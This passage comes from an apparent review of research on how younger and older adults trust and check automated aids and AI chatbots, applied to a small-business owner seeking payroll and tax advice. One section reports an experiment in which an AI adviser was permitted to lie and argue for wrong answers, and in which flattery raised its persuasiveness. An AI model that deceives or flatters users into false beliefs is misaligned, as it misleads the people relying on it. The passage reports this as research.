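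Trust ratings depended on the combination of group, type of technology, reliability, and whether the machine gave information or made decisions, and no group was the most trusting in every case. Rovira and colleagues report that the older adults trusted transport technology more than the other kinds. A shop owner's trust in her car's lane-keeping would therefore be a poor guide to her trust in an assistant's payroll advice.

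Rovira and colleagues used the same method for self-driving cars, with 86 younger adults recruited online and 52 adults aged 65 to 87. Each person read eight stories and rated how much they would trust the car in each. The age groups did not differ in trust overall, but younger adults lowered their trust more when the car failed. The evidence for this last finding is weak, because the age difference fell just short of statistical significance for the failed cars alone and was almost absent for the cars that worked.

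It's also hard to say which group's trust was better calibrated, because a story about one failed trip doesn't show how often the car fails. The younger adults may have overreacted if it fails once in 10,000 trips, but the older adults may have been too forgiving if it fails once in ten.

In *The Effect of eHMI Malfunctions on Younger and Elderly Pedestrians' Trust* (Hensch, Kreißig and colleagues, 2022), 19 younger and 17 older adults watched videos of an automated car with a light in its windscreen that signalled its next move. Their ratings of the signal fell after they saw it contradict the car's movements. The older adults rated it more positively throughout, but they did not necessarily learn less from the failure, because both groups could have lowered their trust by the same amount from different starting points.

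Other experiments suggest that older adults react more strongly to poor reliability. Sanchez describes a 2004 experiment he ran with Fisk and Rogers, in which older adults rated an aid that was right 60% of the time lower than one that was right 80% of the time. Younger adults' ratings did not differ between the two. The less reliable aid also hurt the older adults' performance on their other task. Participants had to do extra work when the aid failed, unlike people reading a story about a car that fails. That could explain why older adults were more sensitive to reliability in this experiment and less sensitive in the car study, although the studies differed in many other ways.

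A machine's appearance can also affect trust and behaviour differently. Pak (2012) reports in *Decision support aids with anthropomorphic characteristics influence trust and performance* that a slightly human-like aid mainly affected younger adults' trust, but influenced how much both younger and older adults depended on it. If that holds for AI assistants, a human-like appearance could change how much an older person relies on an assistant without changing how much she says she trusts it. Pak, McLaughlin and Bass used stories about human-like health aids and found that trust depended on the rater's age and gender, and on the aid's apparent age, gender and reliability.

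### Does workload explain the conflict?

Ho and colleagues argue that older adults are more complacent than younger ones only when their workload is high. The flight simulations fit this idea, since the age gap appeared with three tasks but not with two. But the two-task and three-task results come from separate experiments, and Vincenzi and Mouloua's older participants did not rate their workload higher than the younger ones did. In the medication experiment, older adults did report a higher workload, and they made more mistakes.

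However, a heavy workload alone does not seem to make older people overrely on automation. In the harvester simulation, which kept people busy with two tasks, older adults checked alarms more than younger adults did. Johnson (2004) used another two-task simulation, with an aid that warned of engine failures and was right 80% of the time. According to Mayer and colleagues, older adults depended on it less than younger adults did.

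Heavy workload makes failures harder to catch. In *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (2025), participants had to resolve conflicts that the automation had missed. They were 1.75 times less likely to resolve one for each point their workload rose above their own average. Greater fatigue also made them less likely to do so. Surprisingly, participants did better when they trusted the automation more than usual, so momentary rises in trust don't explain the missed failures. These results don't show that workload harms older people more than younger people.

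Pak, McLaughlin and colleagues (2016), in *The effect of individual differences in working memory in older adults*, tested the common assumption that older people depend too much on automation because their working memory declines. Those with stronger working memories performed better when the automation was right, but when it was wrong, older adults performed poorly regardless of working memory. Recovering from those failures may have been too hard for anyone in the group, but the result does not support the idea that a better working memory protects older people from a machine's errors.

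### Error type and the difficulty of checking

The type of error explains some of the differences in what people do, but not which age group relies more. On the harvester, false alarms made people of both ages look more when an alarm sounded, and misses made them look more when it was silent. The effect of error type on older adults' trust is inconsistent. Sanchez reports that older adults in Johnson's experiment judged the aid less reliable when most of its errors were false alarms. But in a study by Kantowitz and colleagues, misses lowered older adults' trust in a traffic information system more than false alarms did. People in Johnson's experiment had to take an extra step to check false alarms, and the traffic study was less demanding. People may have resented the added work more than the type of error.

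The difficulty of checking seems to explain more. On the harvester, pressing one key revealed whether there was a deer, and older adults checked more than younger adults. In Johnson's experiment, participants could check the aid by calling up a pair of gauges, and older adults depended on the aid less. In the medication experiment, participants had to compare an instruction with a regimen they might not remember, and older adults accepted more wrong instructions. So older people may be at least as willing to check as younger people, but more likely to let errors through when checking depends on memory or a difficult judgement.

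In a luggage-screening experiment by McCarley and colleagues, an automated aid helped younger adults distinguish bags that contained a target from bags that did not. It did not help older adults, even though both groups considered it equally reliable. This may be because the older adults still had to judge a cluttered image for themselves.

Other evidence suggests that older people may check readily but spend some of that effort where it does little good. Sanford and Maule had people look for faults in three machines that produced 60%, 30% and 10% of the faults. Ho and colleagues report that, with practice, younger adults learned to check the worst machine more often, but older adults did not. The older adults on the harvester likewise kept checking alarms that had always been right.

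This explanation comes from comparing a few experiments that also differed in their tasks, rewards and participants, and it doesn't easily account for the flight simulations, where anyone could watch the gauges. To test it, researchers could give younger and older adults the same aid, but make the aid easy to check for half of each group and hard to check for the rest. If the explanation is right, an age gap in accepted errors should appear mainly when checking is hard.

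### From alarms to AI assistants

An AI assistant that sorts a shop's invoices every night is much like the automation in these experiments, so the owner may grow complacent about it as the volunteers did. The harvester's final error also suggests that if the assistant's past mistakes have all been invoices put in the wrong category, she may check the categories and overlook an invoice it has paid twice.

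A question about overtime is more like the medication experiment, because the owner can't press a key to see the correct rule. Even an easy check, such as reading the official guidance for half an hour, takes about 2,000 times as long as the average of 0.87 seconds that participants held down the space bar in the harvester experiment. Older adults' readiness to check alarms is therefore poor evidence that they would check a chatbot's legal or tax advice.

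An alarm is either right or wrong, but a single fluent chatbot answer can give the correct overtime rate and the wrong rule about who qualifies for it. If the answer leaves out an exception, nothing prompts the owner to check, just as nothing prompts a study participant to look when the indicator stays silent despite a deer in the field.

Reliability figures do not transfer directly to AI assistants either. Sanchez's figure of 95.4% includes the 179 intervals in which there was no deer and the indicator correctly did nothing. Some researchers count only the intervals with a correct alarm or an error, and by that measure the indicator was right in 50 of 61, or 82%. An assistant's accuracy is measured only on the questions it is asked, so it is fairer to compare the indicator with an assistant that answers 82% of questions correctly than with one that answers 95.4% correctly.

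The biggest difference between these studies and using an assistant may be feedback. Harvester participants found out within seconds when they had made a mistake, yet younger adults still needed about half an hour, or 120 intervals, to learn which alarms they could accept without looking, and older adults needed longer. An owner who asks an assistant two questions a week would take more than a year to see 120 answers, and nobody would tell her which were wrong.

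## Experiments comparing younger and older adults using AI chatbots

A chatbot experiment can show which age group's trust is better calibrated only if some of the chatbot's answers are wrong. If every answer is right, the people who accept the most answers score best, and a business owner who would accept eight of ten wrong answers scores about as well as one who would accept two. Most experiments that compare age groups use accurate answers or questions with no right answer. They still provide some evidence about who trusts chatbots, who intends to check their answers, and who changes their mind.

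### Four generations rate the same accurate answers

*Age and generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust in large language models* (Cohn, Pushkarna and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest of these experiments, with 1,485 American adults aged 18 to 77 who had all used voice technology before. Participants sent 20 prewritten questions about cooking, travel, careers, health and medication to what looked like a chatbot, including whether to take the drug Topamax with Tylenol. The researchers had prepared the answers and believed all of them were accurate.

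Half the participants read the answers, and the other half also heard a synthetic voice read them aloud. The answers began with either "Here's what I found" or "Here's what the system found." After each answer, participants rated its accuracy and riskiness and said whether they would check it against another source. At the end, they rated how trustworthy and human-like the system was.

The table compares each generation with the average of all four. An odds ratio of 0.80 means the odds of a higher rating were a fifth lower than average, and 1.20 means they were a fifth higher.

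| | Generation Z (18–26) | Millennials (27–42) | Generation X (43–57) | Baby Boomers (58–77) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-likeness, in points out of 25 | −1.14 | +0.46 | No clear difference | +0.47 |
| Trustworthiness, odds ratio | 0.64 | No clear difference | 1.24 | No clear difference |
| Accuracy of answers, odds ratio | 0.76 | 1.38 | 1.20 | 0.80 |

Generation Z trusted the chatbot least. Baby Boomers rated it as slightly more human-like than participants did on average but its answers as less accurate, so people can find a chatbot human-like without being more inclined to believe it. People in the middle of the age range rated its accuracy highest.

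This pattern could mislead researchers who compare only two age groups. Comparing students with retired people would show little difference in how accurate they thought the answers were, and would miss the higher ratings from people of ages in between. Grouping everyone over 50 as older would combine the oldest members of Generation X with the Baby Boomers, and the two generations' opposite tendencies could cancel out.

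All the answers were accurate, so the high ratings from Millennials and Generation X were closest to the truth. But these groups might have rated wrong answers just as highly, so the experiment can measure trust but not calibration. The lower ratings from Generation Z and Baby Boomers suggest some undertrust, though someone who expects a chatbot to be wrong one time in ten and can't judge an answer herself has good reason not to call it "completely accurate".

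Hearing the voice raised the odds of a higher accuracy rating by 12%, and the effect did not differ by age. This contrasts with Pak's earlier finding that a slightly human-like aid mainly affected younger adults' trust. Saying "I" instead of "the system" made no difference, but participants may have stopped noticing a phrase they saw 20 times. In this experiment, the voice brought ratings closer to the answers' actual accuracy, but it could encourage overreliance if it also made wrong answers seem more accurate.

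Other studies have found different age patterns, partly because they asked about different things. *Generative AI use before medical visits*, a survey of Polish social media users, found that among people who had used AI for health questions, average trust in AI fell from 4.21 out of 5 at ages 25 to 34 to 1.76 at 65 and over. Those respondents rated AI in general, while the Americans had just read 20 accurate answers. Cohn and colleagues cite an experiment in which older adults found a virtual assistant that displayed emotion more trustworthy than younger adults did. They also cite research in which younger adults were more willing than older ones to trust chatbots with their personal data. An older shop owner might believe a chatbot's answer about overtime but refuse to give it her employees' names.

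### Which answers people say they would check

Age had no clear overall effect on whether participants said they would check an answer. But it did affect which answers they would check.

| Topic | Odds ratio for checking, per standard deviation of age | What a 50% chance would become |
|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 0.76 | 43% |
| Travel | 0.89 | 47% |
| Careers | 0.91 | 48% |
| Health | 1.15 | 53% |
| Medication | 1.40 | 58% |

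One standard deviation of age was roughly 17 years in this sample. The odds ratios measure how far the effect of age for each topic differed from its overall effect, and the percentages hold only if that overall effect was zero. With each additional 17 years of age, the odds of checking a medication answer rose by about 84% relative to the odds of checking a cooking answer.

The pattern is reassuring if it reflects attention to the stakes, since a mistake about medication can do more harm than a mistake in a recipe. It also partly fits Hess's theory that older people save mental effort for what matters. But older people may instead check recipes less because they know more about cooking. Cohn and colleagues suggest that medication answers may seem riskier to older people, who are more likely to take several medicines. Yet their analysis had already adjusted for each participant's ratings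 of each answer's risk and accuracy. If their explanation is right, it must involve something those ratings missed, such as how much a topic matters to the person.

Payroll is hard to place in the table. A mistake can be expensive, which makes payroll more like medication than cooking. Participants also said they were less likely to check career answers as they got older, but career advice may matter little to someone close to retirement. A 66-year-old still running a shop has more reason to care about a work question.

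Participants also only had to say whether they would check, by choosing "yes," "maybe" or "no," which is easier than finding and reading another source. An owner who intends to check an overtime rule may still skip the check when a customer comes in.

### Changing one's mind about a moral dilemma

Tamura and colleagues measured whether people changed their answers, instead of asking what they would do. The study had 130 participants in Japan, 56 aged 19 to 28 and 74 aged 65 to 83. They considered two versions of a dilemma in which a runaway trolley will kill five people. In the switch version, they could divert the trolley onto a track where it would kill one person. In the footbridge version, they could stop it by pushing a man off a bridge. They rated the act on a six-point scale from "definitely inappropriate" to "definitely appropriate".

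An experimenter then reminded each participant whether they had approved of the sacrifice and showed them a video of ChatGPT writing an argument for the opposite view. The participant read the argument aloud and rated the sacrifice again.

| Reversed their judgment | Aged 19–28 | Aged 65–83 |
|---|---|---|
| Switch | 23% | 39% |
| Footbridge | 32% | 41% |

Older adults reversed more often than younger adults in both dilemmas, but the evidence for an overall age difference is weak (*p* = .08). The evidence is somewhat stronger that older adults moved further along the scale, though only in the switch dilemma and not in the footbridge dilemma.

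Confidence may have hidden part of the age difference. The older adults were more confident in their first answers to the switch dilemma, averaging 3.70 out of 5 compared with 2.86 for the younger adults, and confident people were less likely to reverse their answers. The unadjusted odds of reversing in this dilemma were about 2.1 times as high for older adults as for younger adults. After adjustment for confidence and several other factors, they were 4.6 times as high, though this estimate is very uncertain (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 15.5).

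In the footbridge dilemma, the 30 older adults who reversed scored lower than the other 44 on nine of ten subtests of an intelligence test. Across both age groups, people who scored 15 points higher on the whole test had about 60% lower odds of reversing. Neither result appeared in the switch dilemma, which suggests that weaker memory or slower thinking doesn't generally make people easier to persuade. The older participants had high IQs for their age, averaging about 116, so the experiment may understate the effect of cognitive decline.

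General trust in AI did not predict who reversed, but people were more likely to reverse if they found the dilemma difficult. In the switch dilemma, they were also more likely to reverse if they were unsure of their first answer. Confidence had a similar effect in *Algorithm, expert, or both?*, an experiment with an advice-giving algorithm instead of a chatbot. People were about half a percentage point less likely to change their decision for each additional point of confidence on a 100-point scale. So asking an owner how sure she is about the overtime rule may reveal more about what she will do with an assistant's answer than asking whether she trusts AI.

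In the algorithm experiment, by contrast, reliance on advice fell by 0.36 percentage points per year of age. At that rate, a 65-year-old would be about 11 points less likely to follow the advice than a 35-year-old. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, which covers advice in general, cites evidence that people give advice more weight after 65. Tamura's older group were all 65 or over, so reliance could fall through working life and rise afterwards, but no single experiment here shows both.

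Few of Tamura's older participants had used a chatbot before, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of age from those of inexperience. Every participant also received a counterargument. No group answered twice without one, and no group heard the same argument from a person, so it's impossible to tell how many participants would have changed their minds anyway.

More importantly, the dilemmas have no agreed right answer, so they can show that the chatbot influenced people but not that people relied on it too much. Participants who changed their answer may have deferred to the chatbot because it was fluent, or may have heard a good argument for the first time, and those who kept theirs may have been thoughtful or stubborn.

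An overtime question is different because the answer can be checked against a rule. If the law covers part-timers and an assistant persuades the shop owner to drop her belief that they never qualify for overtime, she has corrected a mistake. If she began with the right rule and the assistant talked her out of it, she has overrelied on the assistant. An experiment that recorded only whether she changed her mind would score both cases the same.

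### When some of the answers are wrong

Two recent experiments included wrong AI answers and reported results by age, though neither had many older participants. Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026), in *When AI Persuades*, showed 205 adults 40 multiple-choice questions on subjects that included business and law. The AI's answer was right on 10 questions and wrong on 30, and each came with an explanation supporting it. Participants rated their trust from 1 to 7.

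People aged 18 to 24 trusted wrong answers only 0.14 points less than right ones. The difference was 0.60 points at ages 45 to 54, 0.57 at 55 to 64, and 1.07 at 65 and over. Taken at face value, these results show that older people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

Only five participants were 65 or older, and another 22 were 55 to 64. Without those five, the results show no improvement after the mid-40s. The statistical test also treated all 40 ratings from each person as independent, so the five oldest participants counted as about 200 observations, which makes the result for their group look far more certain than it is. The researchers recruited from a university as well as online, so many of the youngest participants may have been students, and the groups probably differed in more than age.

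Even the 0.57-point difference is small on a seven-point scale, and participants did not have to act on any answer. Three-quarters of the answers were wrong, a much higher share than an owner would expect from a useful assistant, and people may be worse at spotting errors when errors are rare.

In *But it sounded confident*, Denecke and Gabarron (2026) used a more realistic mixture of advice, showing 115 adults, mostly in Germany, Britain and Switzerland, ten accurate and five inaccurate pieces of chatbot advice about problems such as chest pain and heartburn. People trusted the inaccurate advice about two points less on a seven-point scale, but some still thought it was accurate. Only 11% agreed that a piece of wrong advice about heartburn was accurate, but 36% agreed with wrong advice about a headache with disturbed vision. Denecke and Gabarron judged the accuracy of the advice themselves,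 without a clinician to confirm it.

Age was not significantly associated with trust (*p* = .333). Trust fell by an estimated 0.06 points with each step up through five age groups. Even at the far end of the 95% confidence interval, the oldest group would trust the advice only about 0.7 points less than the youngest. A large age difference in average trust therefore seems unlikely in this sample, although only 19 participants were 55 or older.

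However, average trust could be the same at every age even if calibration differed. Suppose younger people rate their trust in right answers at 5 and wrong ones at 3, while older people rate theirs at 5.5 and 2. With ten right answers and five wrong ones, both groups average 4.33, yet the older group is much better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Denecke and Gabarron did not test whether the effect of accuracy changed with age, so their result neither supports nor contradicts the age pattern that Fan and colleagues found.

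### Advice about money and law

Experiments on financial and legal advice are closer to the decisions an owner makes, but they provide little evidence about age. In *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026), 400 South Korean employees divided an imaginary pension balance among eleven products, with a bonus that depended on performance. They then saw either a cautious or a riskier AI recommendation and could revise their choices. About 37% of the difference between the recommendations carried over into their final portfolios. If one recommendation had put 20% into risky products and the other 80%, people's final holdings of those products would have differed by about 22 percentage points.

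Four-fifths of the participants revised their portfolios, and most of those moved about halfway towards the advice. Compromising can be sensible for a pension, where people reasonably differ over risk, but a business owner can't usefully enter a figure on a tax return halfway between her own and the assistant's. The researchers recruited only people aged 35 to 55 and excluded the self-employed, so the sample contained neither older adults nor business owners.

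*Trustworthy FinAInce* (2026) asked 285 Americans aged 18 to 70 to rate advice about matters such as credit card debt and travel insurance. The researchers checked all the advice for accuracy, so the study cannot show whether people would catch a mistake, and their planned analyses did not compare age groups. *Objection Overruled!* (2024) asked lay people how willing they were to act on legal advice from ChatGPT or from British lawyers about traffic, planning and property law. It compared sources of advice and did not test how people of different ages respond to right and wrong answers.

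### An experiment with business owners

No one seems to have run an experiment that gives younger and older business owners a mix of right and wrong AI answers about business tasks. Such an experiment would be fairly simple to design, but recruiting the owners would take work.

A future experiment could recruit people who run firms with fewer than ten employees and have no background in technology or accounting. Three age bands, such as 30 to 42, 43 to 57 and 58 to 75, would reveal any peak in the middle like the one Cohn and colleagues found. Within each band, half of the participants should be regular users of AI assistants and half should be beginners, so that age and experience vary separately, as they could not in Tamura's sample.

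If researchers match younger and older participants on AI use, the results may apply less well to typical older owners, because a 70-year-old who uses an assistant every day may be unusually curious or well educated. They could address this by also recruiting a group of beginners and randomly assigning some of them to practise for a few weeks.

Each owner might answer 24 questions about overtime, sales tax, refunds and supplier contracts. An accountant or employment lawyer would prepare a right and a wrong answer for each question, equally fluent and similar in length. Each owner would see six wrong answers, chosen at random so that across the experiment the wrong answers would not fall on harder questions than the right ones. A good assistant would probably get fewer than six in 24 wrong, but if only one answer in ten were wrong, each owner would see just two or three wrong answers.

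Before seeing the assistant's answer, the owner would record her own, if she had one, and how sure she was of it. She could then accept the assistant's answer, reject it, or spend some of her time looking up the rule in official guidance. Her payment should depend on the result. She might lose $2 for accepting a wrong answer and 20 cents for rejecting a right one, the same ten-to-one ratio as in the earlier example of the shop owner, the baker and the florist.

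*Trustworthy FinAInce* is useful for choosing the questions because its scenarios combine high or low stakes with advice that is easier or harder to evaluate. If older owners did as well as younger ones when one line of guidance answered the question, but worse when they had to combine information from two pages, that would support the idea, suggested by earlier automation experiments, that the difficulty of checking causes much of the age gap. If older owners were careful only when the stakes were high, that would fit Hess's theory instead.

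The analysis should separate the chatbot's right answers from its wrong ones, as *The Decision to Verify* (2026) does in a study of people searching for information with a chatbot. Trust helped participants when the chatbot was right but made them less accurate when it was wrong. Averaging all the answers together could have hidden both effects.

Suppose younger owners accept 90% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones. The table shows four ways older owners might differ. The last column gives *d′* ("d-prime"), a standard measure of how well people tell two things apart. It is *z*(right answers accepted) − *z*(wrong answers accepted), where *z* converts a proportion into standard deviations on a bell curve.

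| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | *d′* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Younger owners | 90% | 50% | 1.28 |
| Older owners, if more trusting | 95% | 65% | 1.26 |
| Older owners, if warier | 80% | 35% | 1.23 |
| Older owners, if worse at spotting errors | 90% | 65% | 0.90 |
| Older owners, if better at spotting errors | 90% | 35% | 1.67 |

Older owners accept 65% of the wrong answers in two of these cases, but for different reasons. If they are simply more trusting, they can tell right answers from wrong ones about as well as younger owners, and a reminder to be careful might be enough. If they are worse at spotting errors, they would benefit more from help identifying doubtful answers.

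The experiment would need more older participants than earlier ones have had. Fan and colleagues had 27 participants aged 55 or over, and Denecke and Gabarron had 19. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference if one age group accepted 50% of wrong answers and the other accepted 60%, researchers would need about 384 independent decisions in each group. Decisions by the same person are not independent, because some people are more trusting than others. If each owner saw six wrong answers and the correlation between one person's decisions were a modest 0.2, each group would need 768 decisions, or about 130 owners.

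## Experiments on whether people notice that an assistant is unreliable

People can match their trust to an assistant's reliability only if they find out about some of its mistakes. Participants in the harvester simulation learned within seconds whether an answer was correct (ground-truth feedback), but users of AI assistants often do not.

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants first answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, and said how sure they were of each answer. For one question, they had to say whether the water in a swimming pool rises or falls when someone moves a rock from a floating canoe into the pool. In the first two experiments, participants got 49% of the questions right, about what they would have scored by guessing.

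Each participant then discussed five of the questions with an adviser and answered them again. The adviser was usually an AI model that the researchers told to argue for a particular answer and allowed to lie. In the first four conversations, it argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant, and the researchers counted how many people switched to its answer. Only some participants saw the correct answer after each conversation.

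| Experiment | Participants (average age) | Feedback | Switched if adviser had always been right | Half right | Always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 123 undergraduates (21.6) | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 | 128 undergraduates (21.3) | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 | 420 undergraduates (21.3) | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3 | Same sample | No | 38% | – | 48% |
| 4, AI adviser | Adults recruited online (36.8) | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |
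| 4, human adviser | Same sample | Yes | 51% | 45% | – |

In the first two experiments, the fifth question was one the participant had felt unsure about. People who received feedback were less likely to follow an assistant that had misled them before, while about nine in ten of those who received no feedback followed it regardless of its record.

In Experiment 3, the assistant argued against a correct answer that participants were, on average, 95% sure of. Without feedback, 48% of people gave in to an assistant that had always been wrong, compared with 38% for one that had always been right. This difference could be due to chance.

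In the fifth conversation of Experiment 3, everyone who switched answers gave up a correct answer for a wrong one. Among participants whose assistant had a perfect record until then, 67% switched. They had correctly learned from feedback that their assistant was reliable. Feedback protected people from a bad assistant, but it didn't help them notice a good assistant's first error. A small-business owner's assistant is likely to be much more like the reliable one in the experiment.

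The assistant's arguments also influenced participants. In Experiment 3, about half of the participants saw only a one-line hint giving the assistant's answer, and 17% of this group switched, compared with 42% of those who had a conversation.

### Resisting an error without doubting the assistant

People who received no feedback resisted some false arguments. In the first four conversations of Experiment 3, when the assistant disagreed with them, they adopted its answer 81% of the time if it was right and 48% if it was wrong. Yet those who had heard four false arguments were no more sceptical in the fifth conversation. Jones and colleagues suggest that people may feel sure enough to keep their own answer but not sure enough to conclude that the adviser is unreliable.

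An experienced owner may not need anyone to confirm an error in her own trade. An upholsterer can tell from her own knowledge that the assistant has recommended too little fabric, but that knowledge gives her no feedback when the assistant misstates a payroll rule. Applying this to older owners is an inference, since the participants were mostly young and the questions had nothing to do with their work.

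Confidence gives people some protection against wrong advice. Jones and colleagues estimate that an AI adviser will talk 82% of people out of a right answer if they are 50% sure of it, but only 60% if they are 90% sure. However, 45% of the answers that participants gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong.

### Human advisers, flattery and effortful thought

In Experiment 4, some participants got advice from another participant instead of an AI model. Over all five conversations, participants ended up with their adviser's answer 83% of the time when the adviser was an AI and 65% of the time when it was a person. The AI was already more persuasive in the first conversation, before either adviser had a track record. A good record then helped the AI much more than it helped the human advisers.

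The human advisers had no special knowledge and had to argue for their assigned answer even if they thought it was wrong. The result might apply to a shop owner who phones her sister about overtime, but it is weak evidence of how an assistant compares with an accountant.

After adjustment for other features of the conversation, the odds that an AI adviser would persuade someone were about 1.8 times as high when it flattered them, and about 2.5 times as high when it did so in its opening message. Flattery, a common form of sycophancy, was not randomly assigned, so it may not have caused the persuasion.

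People who enjoyed effortful thinking were harder to persuade, by about four percentage points for each standard deviation on a questionnaire. People who rated themselves as knowledgeable about a subject were no harder to persuade than others. Hess's theory is that people become less drawn to demanding thought for its own sake as they age, which implies that older owners might be easier to persuade. That is an inference too, because only the three experiments on undergraduates included the questionnaire. The effect would be small even for a difference of a full standard deviation.

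### Habitual users and wrong health information

Jones's no-feedback results give reason to doubt that frequent use teaches people when an assistant goes wrong, although five short conversations are a poor substitute for months of use. In *Trust in Generative AI for Health Information Consumption*, Ahmed, Leroy and colleagues (2026) asked whether people who already depend on AI are worse at telling correct information from incorrect information.

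One randomized experiment included 338 business students, nearly all aged 18 to 30, and a second included 563 online workers, whose average age was 31.7. Only 19 of the workers were over 50. Participants saw a patient's original hospital discharge instructions beside a version written by an AI model. The AI version was either accurate or contained wrong medical details, in three places in the first experiment and six in the second. Participants then rated their trust on a five-point scale. They had also completed a questionnaire about how much they depended on AI.

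In both experiments, people trusted the accurate text more, but the difference was smaller among those who reported more dependence. In the second experiment, the estimated difference was 0.66 points for someone whose dependence score was one point below average, 0.20 points for someone with an average score, and zero for someone about half a point above average.

The researchers also put key parts of the AI text in bold for half of the participants, including all six wrong details in the second experiment. The bolding had no significant effect on trust, even though the correct text was right beside the AI text. Bold type shows people where to look but doesn't make them compare the two texts, as a prompt to check might.

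The study does not show that habitual use caused the problem. The researchers measured how much people depended on AI rather than assigning them a level of dependence, and less careful readers may come to depend on AI more. The ratings are also weak evidence of whether people noticed the errors, because nobody had to find them. Two of the four trust questions in the second experiment were about AI tools in general, so a person could spot every mistake in the text and still express trust on those two questions.

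It is unclear how this applies to older owners. Many have used AI less than younger people and so may depend on it less, but an owner who asks an assistant about everything for two years could become like the dependent participants.

### How slowly trust follows performance

People's stated trust in an AI assistant often barely changes, even when they get feedback on every answer. *The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) analysed data from 240 people who used AI for help with grammar, travel planning and questions about images. After each of 30 answers, participants learned whether the AI had been right and estimated its future accuracy. The estimate did not change in 67.3% of cases.

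People can reasonably leave their estimate of an assistant's accuracy unchanged after seeing another answer. Suppose someone thinks an assistant is right 80% of the time and gives that belief as much weight as ten past answers. Another right answer should raise the estimate to (8 + 1)/11, or about 82%, a change too small for many people to bother reporting. A wrong answer should lower it to 8/11, or about 73%. Consistent with this, people changed their estimates more often when the result was further from what they expected.

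Some participants never changed their estimates, although these were off by about 30 percentage points at both the start and the end of a task. The others began about equally far off and reduced the gap to 21 points over ten answers.

*How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?* (Strickland, Farrell and colleagues, 2024) used earlier experiments in which students classified ships with the help of an automated aid. The aid's reliability usually changed without warning. After each of 120 or 160 decisions, the students saw whether the aid had been right, but on average their estimates of its reliability lagged behind its actual reliability and never fully caught up. The aid's latest result also had a large effect on their estimates.

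The delta rule, one of the simple learning models that Strickland and colleagues compared, shows how both things can happen:

new estimate = old estimate + *α* × (result − old estimate)

The result is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *α* is the speed of learning. If *α* is 0.1 and an owner thinks her assistant is 90% reliable, one error lowers her estimate to 81%, and six right answers bring it back to about 90%. If she doesn't notice an error, she counts it as a right answer, so her estimate goes up when it should go down.

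People's first impressions of an aid can also last. In *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence* (Holland and Neyedli, 2025), 80 online workers judged whether 300 images contained more orange or more blue. The automated aid improved from 50% to 100% reliable for half of them and declined from 100% to 50% for the rest. Although participants were told the right answer for every image, neither group's trust followed the aid's reliability. The people who started with a perfect aid trusted it more throughout.

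People's behaviour may again differ from what they say. In a similar experiment without feedback, Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024), in *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, found that stated trust stayed flat, but participants became slightly more likely to switch to the aid's answer as the aid improved and slightly less likely as it declined. Perhaps they adjusted without feedback, unlike Jones's participants, because they could see the colours for themselves.

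An owner who first uses an assistant for reminder letters, which it writes well, might therefore trust it too much with payroll, while one who first gets a bad answer about local tax might undervalue its letters for a long time. Older adults using the simulated harvester took longer than younger ones to adjust to the aid's errors, so first impressions might last longer for older owners. However, none of the experiments in this section compared age groups.

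### When an owner finds out

Jones and colleagues point out that feedback outside the laboratory may come late, be hard to interpret or never arrive. The length of the delay depends on the kind of mistake. The delays below are illustrative estimates based on how each mistake would probably be discovered. The last column assumes the owner asks two questions a week.

| Mistake | How the owner might learn of it | Delay | Questions asked meanwhile |
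|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong sum on an invoice | A customer objects | Within a day | 0 |
| Price set too low | The accounts show a thin profit | 6 weeks | 12 |
| Wrong tax or overtime rule | An audit, or a claim by a former employee | 3 years, or never | About 310 |

Of these errors, only the wrong sum resembles the laboratory experiments. If a suggested price brings a poor result, the owner has to work out whether the cause was the assistant's advice, a wet month or a new competitor. By the time she discovers a tax error, she may have forgotten where the advice came from, and the assistant will probably have changed. Jones and colleagues had to use a different model in their fourth experiment because OpenAI had retired the first one.

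The mistakes that take longest to surface are often the most expensive, so an owner's experience can mislead her about how reliable an assistant is on the questions where she most needs to be right. Suppose 10 of an assistant's 100 answers in a year are wrong, but she learns of only two, both arithmetic errors. She would estimate its error rate at 2% instead of 10% and skip some checks worth making.

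People may notice underreliance even less often than overreliance. If an owner rejects correct advice about a tax deduction and pays too much, nobody is likely to complain. An accountant could find both kinds of error much sooner by reviewing a sample of the assistant's tax answers each year, including those the owner rejected.

### Why rarer errors can be harder to catch

As an assistant improves, its user has less reason to check each answer and gets less practice at finding mistakes. If an assistant is wrong one time in 100 and an owner asks it two questions a week, she has about a 35% chance of seeing no errors in a year, even if she would learn of any error immediately.

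In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2023), 193 people with an average age of 20.6 chose vehicles for 120 simulated missions, using an aid that was either 65% or 90% reliable. Those with the more reliable aid made better decisions overall, but were more likely to accept its advice when it was wrong. Showing how the aid had reached its recommendation did not solve this problem.

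Accepting more of the errors can be sensible. Suppose a mistake costs $300, and a $15 check catches 80% of mistakes. Checking is then worthwhile only if the assistant is wrong more than 6.25% of the time. The table shows the results over 100 questions if the owner follows that rule.

| Assistant's error rate | Does she check? | Errors that get through | Cost of checks | Cost of errors | Total cost |
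|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Yes | 2 | $1,500 | $600 | $2,100 |
| 5% | No | 5 | $0 | $1,500 | $1,500 |
| 1% | No | 1 | $0 | $300 | $300 |

More errors get through when the assistant is wrong 5% of the time than when it is wrong 10% of the time, but the owner is still $600 better off at the lower error rate. The danger is that she stops checking anything, even the payroll return, where a mistake costs $1,500 and a check is still worthwhile at a 5% error rate.

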